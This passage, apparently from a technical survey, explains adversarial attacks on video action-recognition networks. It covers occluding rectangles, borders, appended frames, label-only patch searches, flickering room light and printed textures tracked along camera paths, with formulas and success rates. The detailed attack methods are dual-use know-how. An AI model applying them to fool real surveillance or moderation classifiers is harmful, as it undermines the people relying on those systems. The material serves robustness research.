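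Lo and Patel wanted strong attacks of several kinds to train and test a defence called MultiBN. They sampled 40 frames evenly from each video, resized them to 112 by 112 pixels, and put a 30-by-30 rectangle at a random position in each frame. They ran five PGD steps on the pixels inside the rectangles. Each rectangle could take any colours and differ completely from the others.

The original ROA searches for the best position for the rectangle, but Lo and Patel skipped that step to save computation. If the rectangle moves five pixels at a time, it has 17 × 17 = 289 possible positions in each video frame. Testing them separately in all 40 frames takes 11,560 forward passes through the whole video network, while the five PGD steps take the equivalent of about 15. If the rectangle stayed in one position throughout the video, the search would take only 289 passes, because each pass would test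 the same position in every frame.

Lo and Patel also changed AF. Their border is 10 pixels wide and, like the "Occlude" variant from Żołna's team, covers the edge of the picture instead of extending it. They computed a separate border for every video, partly to save computation and partly to make the attack stronger. Their formula updates each frame's border pixels separately, so the colours can change over time.

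The rectangle covers 30 × 30 = 900 of 12,544 pixels (7.2%), while the border covers 112² − 92² = 4,080 pixels (32.5%). AF's main attraction was that it left the content intact, but this version hides almost a third of the picture.

The next table gives the accuracy of undefended networks under these two attacks and two others. In the column for faint changes, PGD could alter every pixel by up to 4 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. For scattered pixels, Lo and Patel picked 100 random pixels in each video frame and used PGD to change them, with no limit on colour. All the attacks were digital, untargeted and white-box.

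| Videos and network | No attack | Rectangles | Border | Faint changes everywhere | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, 3D ResNeXt-101 | 89.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 8.4% |
| UCF-101, 3D Wide ResNet-50 | 88.4% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 11.5% | 10.0% |
| HMDB-51, 3D ResNeXt-101 | 65.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

HMDB-51 contains 6,766 videos of 51 actions. Without an attack, the network is much less accurate on HMDB-51 than on UCF-101, and both the rectangles and the border reduced its accuracy on HMDB-51 to 0.0%. On UCF-101, the rectangles succeeded on at least 99.4% of the videos that the 3D ResNeXt-101 labelled correctly before the attack, and the border on at least 98.2%. Searching for the best position could have improved the rectangle attack on these networks very little, at least for rectangles of this size.

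Part of the damage might come from hiding the action rather than from the adversarial pattern. Lo and Patel did not report results for plain grey rectangles or black borders, which would separate the two effects. Hiding is unlikely to explain much of the rectangles' effect. A 30-by-30 rectangle has 83 × 83 = 6,889 possible positions, and 900 of them cover any given pixel near the centre, so that pixel is hidden in about 13% of video frames, or five out of 40. The 10-pixel border hides the same outer strip in every frame, so lost content could matter more there.

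### More freedom is only part of the explanation

The scattered pixels cover only 0.8% of each video frame, yet they reduced the 3D ResNeXt-101's accuracy to 8.4%. The constant one-pixel border covers 3.5% of each frame, but a network of the same design was still 65.77% accurate under that attack. One difference is that the attacker can choose 100 × 3 × 40 = 12,000 values for each video with the scattered pixels, but only 1,356 values for the entire dataset with the border.

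The difference can't be attributed to change over time alone, because Lo and Patel also optimised their pixels for each video and could place them on the person performing the action. The constant border had to work on videos the attacker had never seen and could not cover any of the picture. Measuring how much keeping a pattern constant weakens an attack would require comparing constant and changing versions on the same videos, with the same positions and the same amount of optimisation.

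The border results show why the amount of optimisation matters. At W = 4, the constant border left 2.05% accuracy with 5,568 values shared by every video. Lo and Patel's border left 1.6% with 489,600 values for each video. In principle, a border that can change is at least as strong as a constant border of the same width, because the attacker could choose not to change it. Lo and Patel's border was also much wider. But they ran only five steps, which limits how much the attack can gain from the extra freedom. The constant border had thousands of updates.

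### Which patterns could exist in front of a camera

The mask formula for stickers describes all these attacks if each video frame t has its own mask Mₜ and pattern pₜ:

(1 − Mₜ)·xₜ + Mₜ·pₜ

Lo and Patel's rectangles have a new mask and a new pattern at every t. A constant border has the same M and the same p throughout. For a printed sticker, the attacker chooses one flat pattern p, and the camera's view of the surface determines the rest:

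Mₜ = Hₜ(M) and pₜ = Hₜ(p)

Here Hₜ is the homography that places the sticker in video frame t. The sticker may shift, shrink and tilt in the picture, but the attacker can't choose those changes separately for each video frame.

These constraints greatly reduce the number of values the attacker can choose. The table gives this number for a video of 40 frames at 112 by 112 pixels.

| Pattern | Free colour values | How an attacker could deliver it |
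|---|---|---|
| 30-by-30 rectangle, new place and colours in every video frame | 40 × 2,700 = 108,000 | An edited file, or a screen that fills the area where the rectangles appear |
| 30-by-30 static sticker | 2,700 | A print attached to a surface |
| 10-pixel border, new colours in every video frame | 40 × 12,240 = 489,600 | An edited file, or a screen around the scene |
| 10-pixel constant border | 12,240 | An edited file, or the fixed edge of a screen |
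| 4-pixel constant border outside the picture | 5,568 | An edited file, or the fixed edge of a screen |

The attacker can also position the rectangles separately in each video frame, although Lo and Patel chose the positions at random instead of optimising them. The attacker chooses a single position for the sticker before filming starts.

A printed rectangle cannot jump to another place and change all its colours between video frames. A screen could display one that does, but the screen would have to be large enough for the jumps and change in time with the camera and the classifier. A classifier that samples 40 of a recording's 250 video frames skips about five out of every six. The attacker would need to know which frames it will use, or make a pattern that works with any selection. A constant pattern doesn't have this problem, because every selection contains the same border.

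Flashing rectangles would also attract attention, so they would not meet Wu and colleagues' definition of a physically realisable attack, which requires the attack to look unsuspicious. Lo and Patel use the term more loosely, for the digital representation of a physical attack. Their rectangles digitally represent stickers, but don't move as stickers do.

A sticker on an object can hide the same detail for the whole video, such as the ball in a clip of somebody playing tennis. The random rectangles in video ROA hide the ball only now and then. A network that withstands them by using the other frames might still fail against the sticker, so Lo and Patel's 0.5% isn't a strict lower limit on the accuracy that a well-placed sticker would leave. A better simulation would fix one pattern to a surface and move it with that surface, which is how later researchers tracked printed textures.

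A constant border is easier to apply. Someone editing a video file can add it exactly as computed, and it will stay in place however the camera moved during filming. Using a physical display is harder, because the border must line up with the edge of the camera's view and, for a video, the camera must also stay still relative to the screen. If the camera shakes, the border moves in the recording, and there is no particular reason to expect a border trained at one fixed position to keep working.

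A changing pattern can also be simple enough to deliver physically. *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021) describes an attack that shifts the colour of each video frame, as a change in lighting might. The shift is the same across the whole picture, so the attack doesn't have to follow any surface. It needs only one red, one green and one blue value per video frame, or 120 values for 40 video frames.

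*MultAV* (2020) multiplies pixel values by crafted noise instead of adding noise to them, and includes video versions of both ROA and AF. Multiplication preserves more of the original picture. A factor of 0.5 turns an intensity of 0.8 into 0.4 and 0.2 into 0.1, so the brighter area is still four times as bright. An opaque sticker would give both areas the same colour. Factors below 1 are closer to a tinted transparent film, while factors above 1 would need extra light. Black pixels stay black whatever the factor, so this method could not colour a black margin around a video.

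### Adding whole video frames instead

*Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes a different attack, which can be confused with adversarial framing because both use the word "frame". This attack adds complete frames that appear briefly at the end of a video, for example black pictures with the words "thanks for watching", and alters only the pixels of those added frames. Adversarial framing changes a narrow strip of the picture for the whole length of the video.

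Both attacks leave the content intact and need access to the file or the video stream. Chen and colleagues argue that an attacker may be able to add to a video without having permission to change what is already there. They also expect viewers to mistake the extra frames for an ordinary ending.

For a single video, the attack solves

minimise over E: λ · ‖E‖ − L(f(X followed by D + E), y)

where X is the original video, D is the plain ending, E is the change made to that ending, and λ sets how strongly the attack prefers small changes. The norm is l-infinity. A universal version sums the loss over many videos to find a single E. Another version adds a penalty that makes the ending resemble the rest of the video in the network's internal features. Its purpose is to avoid a detector that looks for sudden differences between neighbouring video frames.

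In the basic digital tests, Chen and colleagues gave the networks 28 video frames at a time, two of which were the altered ending. These two frames make up 7.1% of the input, almost the same share as Lo and Patel's rectangles. The tests used videos from UCF-101 and HMDB-51 that the networks had labelled correctly. The table shows the percentage of these videos that the networks mislabelled after the attack. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also altered the original video frames directly.

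| Network | UCF-101, altered ending | UCF-101, altered original | HMDB-51, altered ending | HMDB-51, altered original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D-ResNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| I3D-Inception | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| CNN+LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| C3D | 97.3 | 99.5 | 96.8 | 100 |
| ResNet3D | 95.1 | 97.8 | 100 | 100 |

The altered endings worked almost as often and needed smaller changes. Their average absolute perturbation, as Chen and colleagues call it, was between 0.02 and 0.16, compared with 0.20 to 0.31 for changes to the original video. Each attack was computed for a single video on a known network, so these results don't show how well one universal ending works.

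Chen and colleagues suggest that the shared ending makes different videos look more alike to the network, which brings each of them closer to a wrong label. The plain ending may not be enough to change the label. In their example, a bench-press video kept its correct label when they added the plain text, and was labeled "Surfing" only after they altered the added frames.

The advantage is less consistent when the attacker wants a specific wrong label. *Appending Adversarial Frames* (2021), the supplement to the published version, reports tests with five target labels per dataset, using 100 videos per label from UCF-101 and 50 from HMDB-51. In some cases, altering the ending produced the target label less often than altering the original video. Where the success rates were similar, altering the ending usually still needed smaller changes.

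The attack also depends on how the classifier processes a long video. Suppose a classifier splits a video into 15 clips and averages their scores, and the altered ending affects only the last clip. If the correct label scores 0.8 and a wrong label 0.1 in each of the other 14 clips, the correct label still wins with an average of 0.75 to 0.16, even if the last clip gives it 0 and the wrong label 1. A constant border would appear in all 15 clips.

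A classifier that samples frames evenly across a video may miss a very short ending. The ending of a ten-second video would have to last about 0.8 seconds to make up 7.1% of the sampled frames.

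## Finding video patches from the model's answers alone

Every attack in the previous section used the video network's gradients. An outsider can usually only submit a video to the service and read the answer, a step called a query. Some attacks build video patches from queries alone. All the ones described here were tested only in digital simulation.

### Why video makes the search harder

A 112 by 112 pixel image contains about 40 million different upright rectangles. If each of 16 video frames can have its own rectangle or none, there are more than 10^121 arrangements, and the attacker still has to choose the colours. The network can also use any frames that the patch leaves uncovered.

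An attacker who sees only the model's labels has almost no guidance for improving a patch. Suppose a patch lowers the probability of "tennis" from 0.95 to 0.60. The scores would show that the patch helps, but the label is still "tennis", so the attacker can't tell this patch from a useless one. ROA's position search would also fail with labels alone, because it compares losses, which depend on the scores.

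The random search by Croce and colleagues works much better when it has the model's scores than when it has only labels. In *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), it had scores and produced a chosen wrong label for 57% of videos while covering about 5% of the picture. In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), it had only labels and succeeded on 4% of videos, although it could cover 25% of the picture. Both tests attacked a network called C3D on UCF-101. The networks were trained separately and the query limits differed, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

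*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (2019) introduced the first black-box attack framework for video. It reduced the number of queries by estimating the effect of changing whole blocks of pixels instead of single ones. The attack altered the entire picture, and attacks limited to a patch came later.

### Comments that scroll across the picture

Bullet-screen comments are viewers' remarks that scroll across a video as it plays. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Video Recognition Models with Bullet-Screen Comments*, turned them into patches. (This is not the team that appended extra video frames.) An image-captioning model writes the text, and each comment moves one pixel to the left per video frame. The attack chooses only a starting position and an opacity α for each comment, so four comments take 12 numbers. The text blends with the picture:

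new value = (p·α + x·(255 − α)) / 255

Here p is the colour of the text and x is the pixel beneath it. The opacity ranges from 127 to 255. At an opacity of 127, white text turns a pixel value of 100 into 177.

The attack finds the 12 numbers by reinforcement learning, which means adjusting choices according to the rewards they earn. A small network, the agent, assigns a probability to every possible choice. The attack draws 500 sets of choices, queries the classifier with each resulting video x′, and calculates a reward:

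r = log(1 − P(y | x′)) − λ · IoU

The first term rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label y. IoU is the area where comments overlap, divided by the total area they cover, and λ is 0.001. The attack then updates the agent to make choices that earned high rewards more likely. The attack counts as successful only if no comments overlap.

Chen, Wei and colleagues tested two correctly classified videos per action. The comments fooled the three networks on 90.1–99.5% of UCF-101 videos and 91.2–99.0% of HMDB-51 videos. They covered 4.8–7.5% of the picture, and the attack took between 949 and 4,273 queries on average.

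Much of this success comes from making many attempts. Against C3D on UCF-101, choosing positions and opacities at random succeeded on 68.8% of videos, compared with 90.1% for the agent with the same number of queries. In the other five tests, the agent's advantage was only 1 to 8 percentage points.

Plain text rarely makes a classifier output a label the attacker has chosen. In *LogoStyleFool*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted the attack for this purpose and reached a success rate of 14–16% on UCF-101. Tang and colleagues reached only 8–9%.

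### Starting from success and shrinking the patch

Jiang and colleagues designed spatial-temporal differential evolution (STDE), an attack for models that return only a label. It starts with patches large enough to fool the model and shrinks them. The label is enough because the attacker only needs to know whether the smaller patches still fool the model.

STDE doesn't choose any colours. It cuts its rectangles from a second video that shows another action:

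x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·x₂

The attack uses the mask formula with the second video, x₂, as the pattern. For example, the attacker pastes pieces of a billiards video into a surfing video to make the model label it "billiards".

Each candidate attack is a list of numbers. For every video frame, it contains four corner coordinates and a 1 or 0 that switches the rectangle on or off. A 16-frame clip needs only 80 numbers, instead of more than 600,000 colour values.

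The search begins by drawing random candidates until it has 15 that fool the model. These rectangles cover 36% of a video frame on average before any shrinking. According to the pseudocode in the supplement to *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* (2023), the rectangles grow to almost the full picture after eleven failed draws. If that fails too, the attack places them in every frame. The result is then practically a copy of the second video, which the model is already known to label correctly. The method therefore guarantees a success rate near 100%, so the area that the patches still cover at the end is a better measure of the attack's strength.

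STDE compares candidates by a fitness function, where lower is better:

g(x′) = ‖x − x′‖₀ − λ · I if the model gives the wanted label, and ∞ if it does not

The first term counts changed colour values, normally three for each covered pixel. I measures how much the rectangles in different video frames overlap. For each position covered more than once, it adds the number of frames in which a rectangle covers that position. Jiang and colleagues set λ to 1 and expected overlapping rectangles to show more of the second video's action. In their tuning tests, the overlap term reduced the area of targeted attacks only from 21.5% to 20.7% and made no difference to untargeted ones.

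To make a new candidate, STDE combines the best one so far with two others, i and j, picked at random:

P_new = P_best + γ · (P_i − P_j)

K_new = K_best AND (K_i OR K_j)

P contains the corner coordinates, K contains the on-off switches, and γ is 1. This step, called mutation, keeps a rectangle on only if it is on in the best candidate and at least one of the others, so mutation can remove rectangles but never add them. A second step, crossover, shifts corners by up to one pixel and flips one randomly chosen switch, or two in a targeted attack. Without crossover, the search settled too early on large patches.

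This invented example has four video frames of 20 by 20 pixels. For simplicity, each candidate's rectangle has the same corners in every frame where it appears. Corners are given as (row, column), and A is the best candidate.

| Candidate | Top-left corner | Bottom-right corner | Video frames | Pixels covered | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 6) | (14, 14) | 1, 2, 4 | 192 | 384 |
| B | (5, 3) | (16, 15) | 1, 3 | 264 | 528 |
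| C | (3, 3) | (17, 16) | 2, 3 | 364 | 728 |
| After mutation | (8, 6) | (13, 13) | 1, 2 | 70 | Not yet tested |
| After crossover | (8, 6) | (14, 13) | 1, 2, 4 | 126 | 252 or ∞ |

The top edge after mutation is 6 + (5 − 3) = 8, and STDE calculates the other edges the same way. Crossover then moves the bottom edge down by one pixel and switches video frame 4 back on. The new candidate changes 3 × 126 = 378 colour values and has an overlap of 126, which gives a fitness of 252. STDE then queries the model once. If the model gives the wanted label, the new candidate replaces C, the worst of the three, and becomes the best. Otherwise the new candidate's fitness is infinite and STDE discards it.

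### How small the patches become

Jiang and colleagues attacked three networks, C3D, Non-local and TPN, on UCF-101 and on Kinetics-400, a larger collection with 400 human actions. They used one correctly classified video per action and clips of 16 frames, or 32 for Non-local on Kinetics-400. They allowed up to 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. STDE succeeded on every video. The table gives the average share of the video that the patches covered and the average number of queries.

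| Videos and network | Untargeted: area | Untargeted: queries | Targeted: area | Targeted: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 4.06% | 2,600 | 18.70% | 2,700 |
| UCF-101, Non-local | 0.70% | 2,620 | 9.33% | 2,820 |
| UCF-101, TPN | 3.64% | 2,730 | 9.41% | 2,850 |
| Kinetics-400, C3D | 2.06% | 1,800 | 26.10% | 8,310 |
| Kinetics-400, Non-local | 1.03% | 2,783 | 7.02% | 3,751 |
| Kinetics-400, TPN | 6.14% | 2,798 | 20.00% | 3,677 |

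The averages across the six tests are about 3% for untargeted attacks and 15% for targeted attacks. Choosing which video frames to alter mattered most for targeted attacks, where it reduced the covered area by 1.5 to 11.4 percentage points.

The untargeted results are impressive for an attacker who sees only labels. The targeted results are harder to interpret, because if a fifth of a surfing video is billiards footage, "billiards" is a partly correct label. When Jiang and colleagues filled the rectangles with random noise or plain colours instead, untargeted attacks needed larger patches, and targeted attacks could not start because no initial candidate produced the target label. The targeted attack therefore depends on showing the model real footage of the target action. That footage is easy to get, since clips from YouTube worked about as well as clips from the test datasets.

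The query counts are also hard to compare directly, because the bullet-screen attack uses its queries to find a first success, while STDE has one almost immediately and uses the rest to make the patches smaller.

### Rectangles against comments

Jiang and colleagues ran their own test of the bullet-screen attack against C3D on UCF-101. The attack fooled the model on 70.9% of videos with access to its scores and on 59.4% with access only to its labels. The first figure is well below the 90.1% that Chen, Wei and colleagues reported, probably in part because this test used three comments instead of four.

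A more direct comparison kept STDE's search but replaced the rectangles with white comments. All the attacks in this table used only the model's predicted labels and were untargeted.

| Attack on C3D, UCF-101 | Success | Area covered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, reinforcement learning | 59.4% | 6.31% | 4,821 |
| Comments, STDE's search | 65.3% | 6.28% | 1,229 |
| Rectangles, STDE's search | 100% | 4.06% | 2,600 |

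STDE's search found slightly more successful comments than the original bullet-screen attack with about a quarter of the queries, but most of its lead comes from using rectangles of any size filled with real footage. With comments, its targeted success rate was only 17.8%, even though the text covered 23.4% of the video. Filling the letters with footage of the target action raised the success rate to 23.8%.

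### Two defences that did not help

Jiang and colleagues tested STDE against two defences that clean each video frame before classification. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) suppresses areas that look like concentrated noise, and digital watermarking tries to find and erase a patch as if it were a watermark. STDE still succeeded on 98–100% of UCF-101 videos.

The defences made the attack noticeably harder in only a few cases. The largest increase was for targeted attacks on Non-local, where watermark removal raised the area needed from 9.33% to 12.45%. On C3D, LGS reduced the area needed for an untargeted attack from 4.06% to 2.96%, which Jiang's team attributes to the damage that cleaning does to the original video.

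Unsurprisingly, these defences fail against STDE, whose patches are ordinary video footage and don't look like noise. They do better against other patches. LGS lowered the success rate of bullet-screen comments against C3D on UCF-101 from 90.1% to 67.9%. On the same model and dataset, it lowered the success rate of one version of the logo attack by Cao and colleagues from 73% to 40%, averaged over targeted and untargeted attacks.

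### Logos and newer attacks

STDE's main weakness is that its targeted patches hide much of the picture. The logo attacks by Cao and colleagues and Tang and colleagues address this by using a small logo instead. Both recolour the logo in a style that the model associates with the target action, use reinforcement learning to place it, preferably near a corner, and then optimise the pixels inside it.

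Tang and colleagues' version produced the target label for 65% of UCF-101 videos on C3D and 55% on I3D. Its logos covered about 5% of the picture, and the attack took roughly 10,000 queries. Before the final optimisation of the pixels, the rates were 11% and 8%, so a good position and style are not enough for a targeted attack. The logos are much less intrusive than STDE's targeted rectangles, but the attacker needs to see the model's scores.

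Most work from 2025 and 2026 has studied other kinds of attack. In *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to choose video frames and another to choose small regions within them. On UCF-101, the attack needed an average of 306 to 3,243 queries for C3D and two other networks, depending on the type of distortion. But it needs the model's scores, and it distorts the chosen regions instead of covering them. *FeatureFool* (2025) needs no queries to the target model, but it changes pixels across the whole picture. In *Bullet-Screen-Emoji Attack With Temporal Difference Noise for Video Action Recognition*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed an emoji version of the bullet-screen attack.

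Researchers have also used label-only patches against models that combine images and language. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) describes an attack that clearly outperforms earlier black-box methods. Its results are for still images, so they give no reason to revise the results for STDE on video.

### Edits and overlays, not objects

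An attacker would have to apply STDE's patches by editing the video file, because a printed sticker couldn't change size and position between video frames or disappear from some of them. As with other changing patterns, their effect also depends on which video frames the classifier samples.

Comments and logos are more practical overlays, since viewers are used to seeing both. The attacker would still have to make the comments part of the video file, because sites often draw real comments over the video in the viewer's player, where an upload filter would not check them. Tang and colleagues point out that many sites let viewers turn comments off. A comment that stayed on the screen after a viewer did this would look suspicious.

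All these attacks also require many queries to the model. An attacker using STDE would have to submit about 2,700 nearly identical versions of one video, then start again for the next video. That is feasible on a private copy of the model, but a public service could limit uploads or detect the repetition.

Even a patch that stays in one place on the screen is a poor substitute for a printed one. Xia and colleagues' attack became substantially weaker when they optimised a pattern at the centre of the picture without using recorded camera movement.

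## Printed patterns filmed in motion

The first physical attack on a video classifier used coloured light, which falls on the whole scene and so avoids the problem of a moving sticker. Later attacks use patches and account for their movement during optimisation.

### Flickering room light

In *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor shift the colour of each video frame as a whole. Their main target is I3D, a 3D network that recognises 400 human actions from 90-frame clips. The attacker chooses only 270 numbers, while the input has more than 13 million colour values.

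The attack solves

minimise over d: λ · [β₁ · D₁(d) + β₂ · D₂(d)] + average over n of ℓ(f(xₙ + d), yₙ)

The terms in square brackets make the flicker harder to see. D₁, called thickness, is the average squared shift. D₂, called roughness, is the average squared change between neighbouring video frames, plus a similar term that penalises sudden spikes. The classification loss ℓ falls to zero once some wrong label is more probable than the correct one by a set margin. After that, the optimisation only makes the flicker less visible.

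The two penalties produce different patterns. For one juggling video, penalising thickness alone gave an average shift of 2.97% of the pixel range and an average change of 4.84% between frames. Penalising roughness alone gave an average shift of 7.45% and an average change of 2.20%. Pony and colleagues found the second pattern less noticeable, even though its average shift was two and a half times as large.

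The next table gives their digital results on I3D. Success rates cover the videos that the network labelled correctly before the attack, and the last two columns are percentages of the pixel range.

| Pattern computed for | Success | Average shift | Average change between video frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| One action | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| All videos | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
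| All videos, any starting point | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

The last row matters most for a physical attack, because the attacker can't know which video frame the classifier will treat as the first. Pony and colleagues therefore shifted the pattern in time by a random amount at every training step. Universal patterns need much stronger colours than patterns for one video. A colour shift of 15.5% is about 40 levels on the 0–255 scale, which viewers will notice. Some of the effect comes from the flicker itself, since random jumps between the same extremes fooled I3D on 48% of videos.

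For the physical test, Pony and colleagues filmed a person performing actions in a room with a colour-changing bulb that a computer controlled over Wi-Fi. They set the bulb's normal brightness to about half its maximum so that the pattern could darken the room as well as brighten it. They also corrected for the camera's response to each colour, and they used smoother patterns because the bulb takes time to change.

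They tried two versions. In the first, they recorded the scene in normal light, computed a pattern for that recording, and played it on the bulb during a similar scene with different clothing and positioning. In one example, I3D's prediction changed from "ironing" to "drawing" after a delay, because the network's input is the last 90 video frames, or 3.6 seconds of footage from this camera. The second version used a universal pattern and required no knowledge of the room or the action, but its flicker was visible.

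The physical evidence consists of example videos, with no success rate. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) gives 93% as the bulb's result, but that figure comes from the simulation. The simulation only approximates the bulb, because it shifts every pixel equally, whereas a real bulb brightens a white shirt much more than a black one.

### A patch that follows the action

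Du, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *A motional but temporally consistent physical video examples*, attacked action recognition with patches. They used object tracking to create a mask that moves through the video, then recorded the positions of its centre as a map of the motion. They shared gradients across frames to obtain one consistent pattern, as a physical patch requires.

Du and colleagues report a 77.5% success rate against a real-time action-recognition system, but their abstract doesn't state which attempts this figure counts, so it is hard to compare with other results. They describe their attack as the first on action recognition in the physical world, although the flickering bulb attack came a year earlier. The bulb changes the colour of the whole scene over time, while the patch keeps its colours and changes position.

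### One texture on many camera paths

The most detailed study of printed patterns on video models is *Across Viewpoints and Time*, by Xia and colleagues. Their white-box, untargeted method, TARA, computes one texture meant to work on different videos and along camera paths the attacker has not seen. The texture is a circle with a radius of 24 pixels, which gives the attacker about 5,400 colour values, close to the number in the widest border Żołna and colleagues put around a video.

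For video frame t of video i, the attack computes

x̃ᵢₜ = (1 − Mᵢₜ)·xᵢₜ + Mᵢₜ·Hᵢₜ(p)

This is the formula for a printed sticker on video. The mask Mᵢₜ is also reduced wherever a hand covers the texture p. A trajectory is the sequence of homographies Hᵢₜ and masks for a whole video.

This invented homography places the texture on a surface that the camera sees at an angle:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 100 |
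| 0.5 | 1.25 | 70 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 1 |

The centre of the texture is at (24, 24). Multiplying (24, 24, 1) by the matrix gives

a = 1.2 × 24 + 0 × 24 + 100 = 128.8

b = 0.5 × 24 + 1.25 × 24 + 70 = 112

c = 0.005 × 24 + 0 × 24 + 1 = 1.12

The centre therefore appears at (128.8 / 1.12, 112 / 1.12) = (115, 100). By the same calculation, the texture's left edge is at (100, 100) and its right edge is at about (127.1, 100). The left half is 15 pixels wide in the image and the right half only 12.1, because the right side is farther from the camera. If the mask value at the centre is 0.6, the scene intensity is 0.5 and the texture intensity is 0.9, then the resulting pixel intensity is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74.

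A simple use of expectation over transformation (EOT) might draw a random view for every video frame, which would make the texture jump around. With a recorded trajectory, the texture moves as it would in footage from a real camera.

### When videos pull the texture in different directions

The direct approach is to maximise the average loss over all training videos. Xia and colleagues found that this works poorly because the gradients from different videos often conflict. Suppose two texture values have gradients of +3 and −1 in one video, and −2 and +2 in another. The average gradient is +0.5 for both values. Adding 0.5 to each value should raise the loss in the first video by about 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1, but leave the loss in the second roughly unchanged, because −2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.

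TARA addresses this with a first stage called contrastive alignment, which works on the network's internal features instead of its labels. For each video i in a batch, let cᵢ be the features of the clean video and aᵢ the features of the same video with the texture. The attack solves

minimise over p: average over all pairs i ≠ j of softplus( [s(aᵢ, cᵢ) − s(aᵢ, aⱼ)] / τ )

Here s is cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction, and softplus(u) is log(1 + eᵘ). The temperature τ is 0.1, which makes the loss sensitive to small differences. The loss is low when an attacked video resembles other attacked videos more than it resembles its own clean version.

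For example, if an attacked video has a similarity of 0.9 to its clean version and 0.3 to another attacked video, that pair contributes softplus(6), or about 6.0. If the texture changes those similarities to 0.4 and 0.8, the contribution falls to softplus(−4), or about 0.02. Once the texture moves many videos towards the same region of feature space, their gradients point in similar directions more often.

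However, a large change in the features doesn't guarantee a wrong label. The second stage, task refinement, therefore lowers the probability of the correct label directly:

minimise over p: sum over i of wᵢ · log P(yᵢ | x̃ᵢ)

The weight wᵢ gives more influence to videos in which the texture is hard to see. Before scaling the weights to add up to 1, the attack calculates each one as

√(median visible area / visible area in video i)

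and limits it to between 0.5 and 2. If the median video shows 40,000 texture pixels in total, one that shows 10,000 gets a weight of 2 and one that shows 160,000 gets 0.5. Without the weights, videos with a large, clear view of the texture could dominate the result.

For the recognition and anticipation models, alignment makes ten passes through the training videos and refinement makes five, for 360 updates in all. Neither loss penalises unprintable colours or sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

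### Recording how a surface moves

To build the trajectories, annotators chose a roughly flat surface in one video frame of each clip and marked where a texture could go. Software tracked a grid of points on that surface, and Xia and colleagues fitted a homography to the points that moved consistently. When tracking failed, they matched that video frame with nearby ones whose geometry they had already checked. Other models detected the supporting surface and the hands and arms in front of it, which gave the visibility mask. Reviewers corrected placements that drifted or had a covered area marked as visible.

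| Source | Task | Clips | Used for training | Used for testing | Annotated video frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-KITCHENS-100 | Predict the next action | 605 | 356 | 249 | 19,251 |
| Something-Something V2 | Recognise the action | 328 | 184 | 144 | 10,204 |
| New recordings | Both tasks | 348 | 0 | 348 | 8,645 |

EPIC-KITCHENS-100 contains first-person videos of people in kitchens, and Something-Something V2 contains videos of people handling everyday objects. Other researchers can use the annotations to test a new texture on the same camera paths, much as *REAP* lets them do with photographs of road signs.

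Some video frames have no usable homography because the surface is out of view or its position is uncertain. The digital tests leave those frames unchanged. On EPIC-KITCHENS, only about 74% of the sampled frames had a valid placement within the picture. The digital attack may therefore be slightly weaker than a real one, since a printed texture doesn't disappear when tracking fails.

### Results along recorded paths

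The next table gives digital success rates on validation clips that were not used to compute the texture. The rates cover only clips that each model classified correctly before the attack. For comparison, Xia and colleagues tested a plain black texture and a patch optimised with EOT.

| Model | Task | Black texture | EOT | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA2-L | Next action | 3.3% | 25.1% | 26.1% |
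| V-JEPA2.1-B | Next action | 5.0% | 57.1% | 67.1% |
| AVT-B | Next action | 5.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| V-JEPA2-L | Recognition | 5.6% | 30.6% | 34.7% |
| VideoMAE-B | Recognition | 10.8% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| InternVideo2 | Recognition | 2.9% | 13.2% | 25.7% |

TARA averages 41.1% on EPIC-KITCHENS and 26.0% on Something-Something, against 35.7% and 20.2% for EOT. The 41.1% average depends heavily on V-JEPA2.1-B, which is much easier to attack than the other two models. Xia and colleagues suggest that model's finer-grained features may also make it more sensitive to a small, persistent pattern.

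TARA's advantage over EOT is less consistent than it appears from the averages. The validation set for AVT-B has only 60 clips, so a difference of five percentage points is about three clips. When Xia and colleagues repeated the V-JEPA2-L experiment on EPIC-KITCHENS with three random seeds, TARA averaged 25.6%, almost the same as EOT's 25.1% from a single run. On VideoMAE-B, TARA beat the black texture by only seven points, so hiding part of the scene may account for much of its success there.

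In another digital test, TARA also worked on DiLA, a model that generates future video frames instead of labels. It raised the average squared error on validation clips from 0.024 to 0.067, compared with 0.033 for the best competing attack and 0.027 for a black patch. The generated frames also changed well outside the area of the texture.

### Why the camera path matters

Xia and colleagues removed parts of TARA to see which mattered. In the first version below, they optimised the texture while it was fixed in the centre of the picture, then tested it along the recorded trajectories like the others. All figures are digital success rates on EPIC-KITCHENS validation clips.

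| Version | V-JEPA2-L | V-JEPA2.1-B | AVT-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed central position | 10.9% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 6.6% |
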